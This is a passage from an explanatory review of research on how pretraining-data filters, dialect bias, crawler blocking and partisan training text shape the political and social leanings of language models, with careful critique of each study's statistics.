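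The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier put 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth. It put 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages and 24 per cent of estate agents' pages in the bottom tenth. A classifier whose only examples of good pages were those linked from Reddit put 43 per cent of game developers' pages in the top tenth. The researchers concluded that some quality classifiers act as topic filters. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations also scored higher, though the relationship was weak.

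The researchers had predicted that the filters would keep more of organisations' pages than individuals', because organisations can afford professional editing. Instead, nearly every filter kept a larger share of individuals' pages. A set of simple rules from the developers of the model Gopher, for example, removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many are lists of products. So these filters do not simply favour institutions over ordinary people, even if some favour particular kinds of people.

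One of four tools for identifying English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a first check for English. Some of the rejected pages were entirely in English but contained names of people, places or products that the tools misclassified as another language. Others were bilingual. Websites from Asia still scored lowest on all four tools after the researchers controlled for topic. A political argument by an Indian or Singaporean writer may therefore be less likely to reach a training corpus than the same argument from London, even when both are in English.

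### Word lists and mentions of women and minorities

Filters against harmful text affect writing *about* a group as well as writing *by* it. To measure this, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found named people in samples of Common Crawl, looked up their gender and origin, and ran seven filters over the text in *What Are They Filtering Out?* The table gives the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

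| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier with Wikipedia as the good examples | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier with OpenWebText as the good examples | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

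The researchers emphasise that the word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But the quality classifiers removed far more text and had the opposite effect. Most of the imbalance existed before any filtering, when women accounted for 21.5 per cent of the mentions. The word list alone would lower that share to 21.2 per cent, while the OpenWebText classifier alone would raise it to 24.7 per cent.

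Part of the word list's effect is intended. Its most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude", and the harm filters removed Western women who were pornographic actors more than Western women in any other occupation. But a word list cannot distinguish pornography from sex education or a news report on abuse. A 2021 study of C4 by Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list also removed non-pornographic writing by and about gay and transgender people.

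*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended the audit to 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8 per cent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5 per cent of those about people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4 per cent of the sentences about women and 47.3 per cent of those about men. The other three filters showed much smaller differences or none, and a list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often.

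These percentages are each filter's share of the text that at least one of the four filters flagged. They do not measure how much writing about a group was removed from the whole web sample. Suppose that 1,000 web sentences mention transgender people and the four filters together flag ten of them. If the word list flagged eight of those ten, its rate in this audit would be 80 per cent, although it would have removed only 0.8 per cent of the mentions.

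Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. The researchers chose many of these sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so this figure is not an error rate either.

The audit included three guardrails, which are separate models that screen text while a chatbot is in use. All three classified as unsafe a sentence accusing the Democrats of using asylum as a pretext to bring in voters, though no pretraining filter had flagged it. Of the sentences that passed the filters but that Alibaba's guardrail classified as unsafe, 22.8 per cent fell under "politically sensitive". Guardrails can therefore flag some political text that the filters allow into the training data.

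### African American Language in twelve corpora

African American Language is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, spoken by many Black Americans. "He be driving", for example, means that he drives habitually. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched for the dialect in 12 open corpora, using a classifier trained on tweets. The classifier found it in 0.007 per cent of documents in RedPajama. The highest share was 0.18 per cent, in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages used as a baseline, the share was 0.0009 per cent.

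The researchers compare these shares with the US population and conclude that every corpus underrepresents the dialect. Population share is a high baseline, since many speakers switch to mainstream English when they write for the public, but one document in 15,000 is still very little.

C4 exists with and without its word-list filter, so the effect of that filter can be isolated. Without the list, C4 has about 395 million documents, and the classifier labelled 447,032 of them as African American Language. With the list, it has 365 million, of which 280,604 got that label. The list therefore removed 37 per cent of the documents with that label but only 8 per cent of all documents.

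However, the classifier makes many mistakes. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out from C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7 per cent of the texts classified with the least confidence, but in only 23.0 per cent of those classified with the most. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The real shares may be lower than the published ones, unless the classifier also missed many genuine examples.

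These mistakes matter more for the team's test of 16 automated filters, 13 of which gave lower scores to African American Language than to mainstream English. The test's dialect texts were ones the classifier had given a probability of at least 0.8, but native speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. Some filters may therefore have been rejecting texts that were lists of keywords, not dialect. The test used a different corpus, so its error rate could differ, but the result is weaker evidence of dialect bias than it first appears.

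A second test used recorded conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics, which certainly contain the dialect or something close to it. Most filters favored the conversations. The web has few transcripts of such conversations, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources limits the dialect's presence more than the filters do.

The dialect text that remains in the corpora is often a poor sample of how people speak. About 12 per cent of the dialect documents in filtered C4 overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. Of the texts in which annotators found the dialect, they judged 51 per cent unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others were company accounts imitating Black speech to sell things. The annotators also judged that 24.5 per cent of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another on this no more often than chance would predict,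 so that figure is a collection of personal judgements. Their agreement about native speakers was substantial.

Adding more of the dialect to the training data would not automatically help its speakers. A model can learn to understand a dialect without imitating it, and the researchers cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English.

None of these audits trained a model on the filtered text, so any effect on output is an inference. But in experimental work described by Stranisci and Hardmeier, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. A later section covers experiments with partisan training text, including its effect on hate-speech detection.

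### Judging speakers by their dialect

The best-known evidence of dialect prejudice comes from experiments on finished models. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be", without mentioning race, and recorded the probability the model gave to words like "intelligent" or "lazy". They also ran the tests on unmatched tweets by different writers, and the published results combine the matched and unmatched tests.

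Researchers tested how 12 models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4, responded to African American English. The words the models associated with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive words, such as "brilliant". A model could therefore give progressive answers to a questionnaire about race and still judge people harshly for how they write, a bias that tests of left–right lean would not detect.

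The next experiments tested how dialect affected the models' decisions. When matching speakers to occupations, the models linked African American English more weakly than standard English to jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and more strongly to cook, soldier and guard. The more strongly they linked an occupation to the dialect, the less prestigious it tended to be. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When sentencing defendants convicted of murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

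The models had to choose between two outcomes based on a single tweet, so the percentages do not predict how a model would behave with a full case file. The comparison between dialects is more informative, particularly for the matched tweets, which had the same meaning. A company that screened job applicants' social media posts with such a model could disadvantage dialect speakers without knowing their race. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could fully explain the results.

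Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice. To study the effect of post-training, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them. All the models tested are now several generations old, so the figures may not describe current chatbots.

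Hofmann and colleagues attribute the prejudice to the pretraining data. The web contains parodies of Black speech, and they argue that filters and human feedback target open racism but leave associations with dialect in place. This explanation fits the corpus evidence, since T5, one of the model families they tested, was trained on C4, where Deas and colleagues found imitation and stereotyped material. The experiments show that dialect changed the models' decisions, but it is still an inference that particular training texts caused this, because neither team removed those texts and trained a new model without them.

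### Parties whose texts models predict badly

A similar question arises for political groups. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) tested how well five base models and their five post-trained versions predict texts from different parties. They used perplexity, which for a text t of L tokens is

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t)),

where P(t) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values mean that the text is more predictable to the model.

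The researchers compared party manifestos in ten languages, matching the parties' texts for length. In each language they ranked five party families by how easy their text was to predict, then averaged the ranks. A family scores 4 if it was always the easiest to predict and 0 if it was always the hardest, and even treatment would give every family a 2. With the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, social democrats scored 3.3, conservatives 2.4, parties further left than the social democrats 2.1, liberals 1.8 and nationalists 0.4. The other models gave similar results.

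The far right's disadvantage is clear in the manifestos but uneven in speeches from the European Parliament. On the speeches, the same model had a perplexity of 17.7 for the Socialists and Democrats and 17.8 for the centre-right European People's Party, the two largest groups, and 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group on the right. Perplexity was 19.7 for the radical left, 20.6 for the liberals, 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members without a group. These gaps compound with length, so a 30-token sentence at a perplexity of 21.7 is about 450 times less probable than one at 17.7.

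The researchers then compared perplexity with the quality of the models' translations across 420 pairs of languages. Groups whose texts were harder to predict generally got worse translations. When a model was given the original speech, the rank correlation between perplexity and translation quality ranged from −0.52 to −0.95. This is expected, because giving a low probability to the correct translation is close to translating badly. A more useful test measured perplexity on the text alone and found correlations from −0.26 to −0.88. With only eight groups, a correlation must be at least about 0.74 in size to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and only the models from the Qwen family reached that in the second test.

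The translation scores come from an automatic comparison of a model's wording with an existing translation. A low score could mean that the model distorted the speaker's position, or only that it chose different words. Readers who depend on machine translation may get less faithful translations of some parties' speakers than of others, but these scores cannot measure how often a translation changes the speaker's political position.

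Post-training made almost no difference to which groups were hard to predict. Across the eight groups, the perplexities of the base and post-trained versions correlated at 0.97 or higher. The inequality therefore originates in pretraining, but this result does not identify the cause. The largest groups make the most speeches, so their texts may be more common in the training data, which may also include the parliamentary records used in the test. A party that relies on stock phrases would also be easy to predict, even if its texts were rare. Lerner and Yvon could not separate these explanations because the developers have not released the models' training data. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could count each party's texts in the corpus and check whether the model is worst at predicting the parties with the fewest texts.

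## Which way does the political text in training data lean?

In the open corpora that researchers have sampled, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones, usually by about two to one. Most documents take no political side. In newer crawls, more of the political text seems to come from partisan sites on both the left and the right, possibly because mainstream news outlets have started to block AI companies' crawlers.

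### Counting documents on each side

Ceron and colleagues have made the most detailed count. The latest version of their study covers six datasets. Four are for pretraining: RefinedWeb, The Pile, Dolma 3 (Olmo 3's main corpus), and Dolmino 3 (a smaller, more selective corpus for a later stage of Olmo 3's pretraining). The other two are for Olmo 3's post-training. One contains example answers, and the other contains pairs of answers with the better one labeled.

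The corpora are too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew random samples, including 200,000 documents each from RefinedWeb and The Pile. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection. The method keeps the first 200,000 documents, then adds each later document, number i in the sequence, with probability 200,000/i, replacing a random document already in the sample. Estimates from samples of this size vary little. In a sample of 100,000 documents from the corpus of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, 4.1 per cent leaned left and 1.5 per cent right. In a second sample of 200,000, the figures were 4.3 and 1.6 per cent.

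Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, then labeled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The prompt included instructions to consider a document's vocabulary, policy positions and omissions. For example, "estate tax" suggests the left and "death tax" the right. If one model labeled a document neutral and the other labeled it left- or right-leaning, it counted as leaning that way. If the models gave opposite leanings, the document got Gemma's label.

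The four pretraining corpora contained between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so 62 to 72 per cent of the documents that leaned either way leaned left. The invented rent-control corpus, with its 64 to 36 split, would fall within this range. The ratios in the post-training data were higher, at 4.46 and 6.28, and a later section examines why.

An earlier version of the study used Meta's Llama 3.1 as the classifier and OLMo 2's data in place of Olmo 3's. It found ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of 2.3 to 3.1 in the pretraining corpora, and of 6.3 and 11.8 in the post-training data. Both versions found more left-leaning documents, but the size of the imbalance evidently depends on the classifier and the corpus. Both count documents, whereas a model trains on tokens. If the right-leaning documents were longer on average, the imbalance in tokens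 would be smaller.

### Why rare errors matter

The researchers tested their classifiers on American news articles from 2019 that human annotators had rated. Qwen recognised 73 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 51 per cent of the left-leaning ones, and Gemma recognised 68 and 50 per cent. They labelled most of the articles they missed as neutral. If they missed articles at the same rates throughout a corpus, the count would understate its left lean. Using Qwen's figures and ignoring false alarms, a measured left-to-right ratio of 2 would correspond to a true ratio of about 2.9.

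False alarms are the bigger worry because neutral documents are so common. Suppose the classifiers label 3.84 per cent of a corpus left-leaning, 1.92 per cent right-leaning and about 94 per cent neutral. If they misread 1 per cent of the neutral documents as left-leaning, that would inflate the left-leaning share by about 0.9 percentage points. The true share would be about 2.9 per cent, and the true ratio of left to right would be 1.5 instead of 2. If they also misread 1 per cent of the neutral documents as right-leaning, the true shares would be about 2.9 and 1.0 per cent, and the true ratio would be about 3. These errors would be roughly ten times larger than the sampling error.

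No one has measured the false-alarm rate on ordinary web pages. In the news test, Qwen gave about 10 per cent of neutral articles a political side. The rate must be much lower on recipes and product pages, since 10 per cent of all neutral documents would be more than all the documents with a political label. But a rate of 1 per cent is quite possible. The rule for combining the two models makes false alarms more likely, because a neutral document is given a side if either model assigns one.

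The classifiers may also be politically biased. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people had judged whether political statements were positive or negative. Naming the party behind a statement changed the models' judgements. Human judges had shown this bias only with extreme parties, but the models also showed it with centre-left and centre-right ones. A web page often reveals its politics through the name of a site or politician, so a classifier could be responding to the name instead of the argument.

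Ceron and colleagues therefore added a check that relies less on language models. They searched the corpora for articles from 94 of the most visited American news outlets, of which human annotators had classified 74 as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. Left-leaning outlets accounted for 85.9 per cent of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 84.6 per cent in Dolma 3 and 79.9 per cent in Dolmino 3.

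The imbalance in these figures is smaller than it looks, because 79 per cent of the outlets on the list lean left. The average left-leaning outlet supplied 1.6 times as many documents to RefinedWeb as the average right-leaning one, 1.5 times as many to Dolma 3 and 1.1 times as many to Dolmino 3. This comparison supports a left lean in the first two corpora but provides little evidence about the third. The classification of outlets is also loose, because an outlet counted as left-leaning if it had more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, even if most of its articles were neutral.

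### What each side writes about, and where

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents mostly cover the same subjects. When the researchers grouped the documents in Dolma 3 by topic, 16 of the 20 largest topics were the same for both, including presidential elections, Israel and the Palestinians, guns and policing, and climate change. The other four topics in left-leaning text were gay and transgender communities, housing and energy costs, gender equality, and racism in the media. In right-leaning text, they were internet regulation, free markets, tax bills in Congress, and Christian faith.

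Left- and right-leaning documents treat those subjects differently. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-5 summarised up to 300 documents from each of the largest groups. On climate change, left-leaning documents stressed urgency and scientific authority, while right-leaning ones stressed economic stability and national sovereignty and expressed caution about rapid regulation.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also tend to come from different sources. Blogs on BlogSpot and WordPress supplied more political documents than any other sites. Among the 25 largest sources in OLMo 2's main corpus, blogs accounted for 17 per cent of right-leaning documents and 12 per cent of left-leaning ones. Established news outlets accounted for 7 per cent of right-leaning documents and 11 per cent of left-leaning ones. The Guardian and HuffPost were the main left-leaning sources. The forum Free Republic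 and the website Townhall were more prominent on the right than older publications such as National Review and the Telegraph.

The gap was wider in OLMo 2's more selective corpus, where news outlets supplied 14 per cent of the left-leaning documents and only 1 per cent of the right-leaning ones. The right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, both fundamentalist Christian sites. A model trained on such data would learn left-wing arguments partly from edited newspapers, and right-wing arguments mostly from blogs and religious websites. It might then write a more polished case for the left even if both sides had the same number of documents, though none of these studies tested for that.

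### Do models take the same side as their data?

Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in each corpus with those of models trained on it. They scored documents on eight broad policies using the (S − O)/(S + O) formula, which ranges from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). The table gives scores calculated from their counts for RefinedWeb, The Pile and two of OLMo 2's datasets. A "liberal" economic policy here means free markets and deregulation, and a "restrictive" financial policy means spending cuts.

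| Policy | OLMo 2's main corpus | RefinedWeb | The Pile | OLMo 2's preference data (post-training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.36 |
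| Liberal economic policy | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.78 |

On all eight policies, more documents take the left-leaning side than the right-leaning side, but the margins vary widely. In The Pile, documents that oppose restricting migration outnumber those that favour restrictions by only 533 to 459.

For the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. They wrote each statement in six ways, combined each version with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers every time, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They scored each statement from −1 (always disagrees) to 1 (always agrees), then combined the statements on each policy:

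stance = Σ |r| × (a × r) / Σ |r|

Here r is the model's score on a statement, and a is 1 if agreeing means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The |r| terms give more weight to statements the model answers consistently. Suppose agreeing with either of two statements supports a larger welfare state, and a model scores 0.9 on one and −0.1 on the other. Its stance is (0.81 − 0.01)/1.0 = 0.8, whereas the simple average is 0.4. The weighting limits the influence of erratic answers, but it also makes models' stances look firmer than they are.

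The researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between the eight corpus scores (x) and the eight model scores (y):

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here r is the correlation, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If the model's scores rise in exact proportion to the corpus's, r equals 1. The average correlation across pairs of models and datasets was very high, at 0.88. Only Pythia, the model trained on The Pile, had no statistically significant correlation. The base models' correlations are less reliable because those models answered less consistently than the post-trained ones.

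Eight points are very few for a correlation. For a single model with a correlation of 0.88, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be moderate or nearly perfect.

The choice of policies also pushes the correlation up. Support is left-leaning for four of them and right-leaning for the other four. A hypothetical model that took the left-leaning side on every policy with equal strength would score 1 on the first four in the table and −1 on the rest. Its scores would not reflect which policies the corpus favours most strongly, but their correlation with OLMo 2's main corpus would be 3.34/√(1.63 × 8), or 0.93, higher than the average for the real models. The published correlation therefore shows that models and corpora both lean left, but it is weak evidence that models copy the corpus's stance on each policy. A better test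 would score every policy so that a positive number means left.

The corpora are also too similar to show whether a model follows its own training data, because a model trained on one of them would match the others almost as well. The stance scores of RefinedWeb and The Pile have a correlation of 0.997, and the average correlation across the four pretraining corpora is 0.96. This similarity suggests that the corpora's different selection rules had little effect on their overall political balance.

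Some of the agreement between models and data could come from the method. Language models labelled the stances of the documents, so if their labels for ambiguous text tended to match the models' own stances, the corpora would appear to agree with language models. Human annotators checked the labels on only 200 documents. When the classifiers detected a stance, they were right a little over three quarters of the time on average, and 69 per cent of the time on law and order. The statements and the documents also do not always cover the same subject. The foreign policy statements are mostly about the European Union, while many of the documents are about the Middle East, Russia or Guantanamo Bay.

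Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect correlation would not prove that the documents caused the models' stances. Proving causation requires experiments in which researchers change the data and retrain the models.

### Supreme Court cases and C4

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2025) makes a more detailed comparison using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each case, an existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with the decision. One case concerned whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Court sided with the churches, as did 77.4 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats.

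The researchers put the same questions to eight models, 30 times each. They then searched five corpora for documents that mentioned keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection", and had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the decision from 1 to 5. Across the cases, the answers from two versions of OLMo, which were trained on the Dolma corpus, had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with the ratings of Dolma's documents. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans.

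This result partly answers the objection to the eight-policy comparison. OLMo's answers varied to some extent with the documents in Dolma, whereas a model that always took the left-leaning side should have resembled the surveyed Democrats. The correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between cases, and with 32 cases its confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.80.

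Other results give less support to the idea that each model reflects its own corpus. GPT-4o matched Dolma and two other web corpora significantly better than it matched any group of people, but OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any of the corpora. Xu and colleagues suspect that its training text in other languages contained a different mix of opinions. Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the eight models tested. Its ratings of 60 documents agreed reasonably well with a human annotator's (rank correlation 0.68).

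OLMo's answers did not correlate significantly with its post-training data. This is weak evidence against a link, because one post-training dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines 15 political topics in the 2019 corpus C4. The researchers had a language model label the documents while role-playing people with different political outlooks, so that no single viewpoint decided the labels. They found that the documents leaned strongly left on social topics such as abortion, gender equality and gay and transgender rights, but were fairly balanced on economic ones.

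The social findings agree with those of Ceron and colleagues, but the economic ones do not. In all the corpora in the table above, documents that oppose free-market policies outnumber those in favour by more than two to one. C4's filters could explain the disagreement, and Xu and colleagues found that C4's stances differed from those of Dolma and two other web corpora. The choice of topics or the labelling method could also explain it. Running both methods on the same documents would settle the question. For now, the evidence for a left lean is stronger on social questions than on economic ones.

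One report claims that the data lean right. In February 2026, PSG Consulting announced in *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* that the largest single source of training data was skewed in both ideology and accuracy. According to Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, an advocacy article about the report, the skew favours right-leaning sources with poor records on facts. This claim is about sources, so it cannot refute the direct counts of documents, which all lean left. A hundred small conservative websites might supply fewer pages than the Guardian alone.

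### Which news outlets block AI crawlers

The mix of political text also changes as websites decide which automated crawlers to allow. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that lists pages crawlers should not visit. The rules can apply to all crawlers or only to particular ones, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot. Compliance is voluntary, but two research teams found in 2025 that both of these crawlers, along with Anthropic's and Meta's, obeyed the file.

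Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites. In August and September 2025, 10.6 per cent of the sites blocked GPTBot completely and 9.5 per cent blocked CCBot. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2 per cent blocked GPTBot.

News outlets were far more likely to block GPTBot, but the rate varied with their political lean and accuracy. The researchers looked up 3,668 outlets on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources on both. They found that 58.0 per cent of neutral outlets blocked the crawler, compared with 19.6 per cent of left-leaning ones and 4.1 per cent of right-leaning ones. The differences by accuracy were just as large. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 per cent blocked it, compared with 8.4 per cent of those rated mixed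 and 3.7 per cent of those rated low.

The researchers repeated the political comparison for 15,200 websites of all kinds, using data on which sites registered Democrats and Republicans had shared on Twitter. They called a site hyperpartisan if its score was at least halfway to that of a site shared by only one party.

| Percentage blocking GPTBot | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets, by rated political lean | 19.6 | 58.0 | 4.1 |
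| Websites, by politics of their audience | 7.3 | 18.5 | 7.0 |

Both measures show that sites in the middle block the crawler much more often than partisan ones. The large gap between left and right appears only in the first measure, so it is less certain. In September 2022, before AI companies' crawling became controversial, sites with balanced audiences blocked Common Crawl about as often as hyperpartisan ones (2.6 and 3.0 per cent). Popular sites also block crawlers more often than obscure ones, so the size of mainstream outlets might explain part of the gap between the middle and partisan sites.

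The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but block other companies', which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. OpenAI can therefore train on news that is missing from newer open corpora, and a competitor without such agreements may have less of it.

### What changed in FineWeb

To see whether blocking had affected training data, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the parts of FineWeb crawled in 2020 and 2025. Text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent of tokens. Hyperpartisan right-wing text rose from 19.3 to 24.8 per cent, and hyperpartisan left-wing text from 18.9 to 22.4 per cent.

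These percentages cannot all be shares of the same total, and the researchers do not state what the totals are. The hyperpartisan figures for English, 38 per cent in 2020 and 47 per cent in 2025, are probably shares of the text from sites with a political rating. They seem too high to be shares of all the English text in FineWeb, which includes many shopping, entertainment and technology pages. Ceron and colleagues found that only about one document in twenty took a political side in similar corpora. The figures for factual outlets are more likely to be shares of all the text, because if they had the same base as the hyperpartisan figures, hyperpartisan sites would have supplied 83 times as much text in 2020 as all the highly factual outlets together.

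The base matters because the partisan share can rise without any increase in partisan text. Suppose a crawl collects 100 articles from rated sites, 40 of them from partisan sites. If blocking removes 20 of the other 60, the partisan share rises from 40 to 50 per cent, although the number of partisan articles has not changed. The reported increase therefore does not show that FineWeb contains more partisan text than before.

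Other figures from the study show the same direction but differ in size. Sites classed as hyperpartisan by the politics of their audiences supplied 27.7 per cent of tokens in 2020 and 31.0 per cent in 2025, again probably as a share of the text from rated sites. Between the periods before and after 2023, the share of text from hyperpartisan left sites grew by 54.6 per cent in relative terms and the share from hyperpartisan right sites by 43.5 per cent, while the share from balanced sites shrank by 11.3 per cent. The right gained more in the 2020–2025 comparison based on ratings, but the left gained more in this one, so the study does not establish which side is gaining more overall.

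Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused these changes. The changes span 2020 to 2025, but OpenAI began to honour robots.txt only in August 2023, more than three years into that period. Common Crawl may also have changed which pages it visited, and some outlets may have published more or less. Counting the text from each site in every crawl, before and after that site introduced its block, would test the effect of blocking more directly.

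A larger partisan share could change which words a model associates with particular groups. In the newest part of FineWeb, the researchers found that "immigrant" appeared with "Republicans", "border" and "detention" more often on hyperpartisan left-wing sites than on balanced ones, and with "illegal", "border" and "Trump" more often on hyperpartisan right-wing sites. If balanced reporting disappears, a model has fewer examples of "immigrant" outside these two contexts.

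### A left-leaning stock and a partisan flow

A corpus can lean left overall while its newest material shifts towards partisan sites on both the left and the right. Ceron and colleagues compared left-leaning with right-leaning material in the accumulated documents. The FineWeb comparison covers new pages and is mainly between partisan and balanced sites.

Suppose that the older crawls in a corpus hold 200 political documents from left-wing sites, 100 from right-wing sites and 300 from balanced ones. A new crawl adds 60, 40 and 50, respectively. Partisan sites supplied half of the old documents but two thirds of the new ones. The ratio of left to right fell from 2 in the old crawls to 1.5 in the new one. In the combined corpus it is 260 to 140, or almost 1.9, because most of the documents are old.

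When a site blocks Common Crawl, earlier copies of its pages stay in the archive. In FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, more than 20 per cent of the tokens from crawls before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl. A developer who trains on the whole archive still gets the newspapers from those years, but one who uses only recent crawls, perhaps to keep a model up to date, gets more of the text from sites that still allow crawling.

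The political lean of the training text could also change eventually. In OLMo 2's corpora, established newspapers supplied a larger share of the left-leaning text than of the right-leaning text, while blogs supplied a larger share of the right-leaning text. If newspapers block Common Crawl and blogs do not, new crawls will lose left-leaning documents faster than right-leaning ones. But if left-leaning and right-leaning text decline at the same rate, as the audience-based figures suggest, the ratio between them will stay about the same while the amount of balanced reporting shrinks.

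## Does training on partisan text make a model partisan?

In most experiments so far, a model trained on left-leaning text ends up to the left of an identical model trained on right-leaning text, though the size of the gap varies greatly. Almost all of these experiments add concentrated partisan text after the model's main training, whereas political text from the web is normally mixed with other text during it.

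Ceron and colleagues found a match between corpora and models, but this does not show that the text caused the lean, so researchers also run experiments. They train copies of one model on different text, keeping the amount of text, the settings and the test the same. If the copies then differ by more than repeated runs usually do, the text caused the difference.

### Six corpora and two small models

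Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They assembled six corpora, with left, centre and right versions from both news sites and Reddit. The news labels came from AllSides, a website that rates outlets' politics. The "centre" Reddit corpus came from forums that are not about politics. To avoid creating hateful models, the researchers removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful. Each Reddit corpus held between 0.8 and 0.95 million short posts, or roughly 33 to 47 million tokens.

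They then continued pretraining two 2019 models on each corpus: RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. They gave both models the Political Compass Test before and after this training. For RoBERTa, the prompt contained a test statement followed by "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "support" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". For GPT-2, they generated responses and used another model to classify them as agreement or disagreement. The test converts the answers into an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

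Training on left-leaning corpora generally moved the models towards the left and the libertarian end, and training on right-leaning corpora moved them the other way. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes. The researchers also divided each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and the later text usually moved RoBERTa further from the centre than the earlier text did.

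Feng and colleagues also report that training on Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. These averages are hard to interpret because shifts in opposite directions have probably cancelled out. A six-point shift from one of the three Reddit corpora would by itself produce an average of 2.

### Partisan models as moderators

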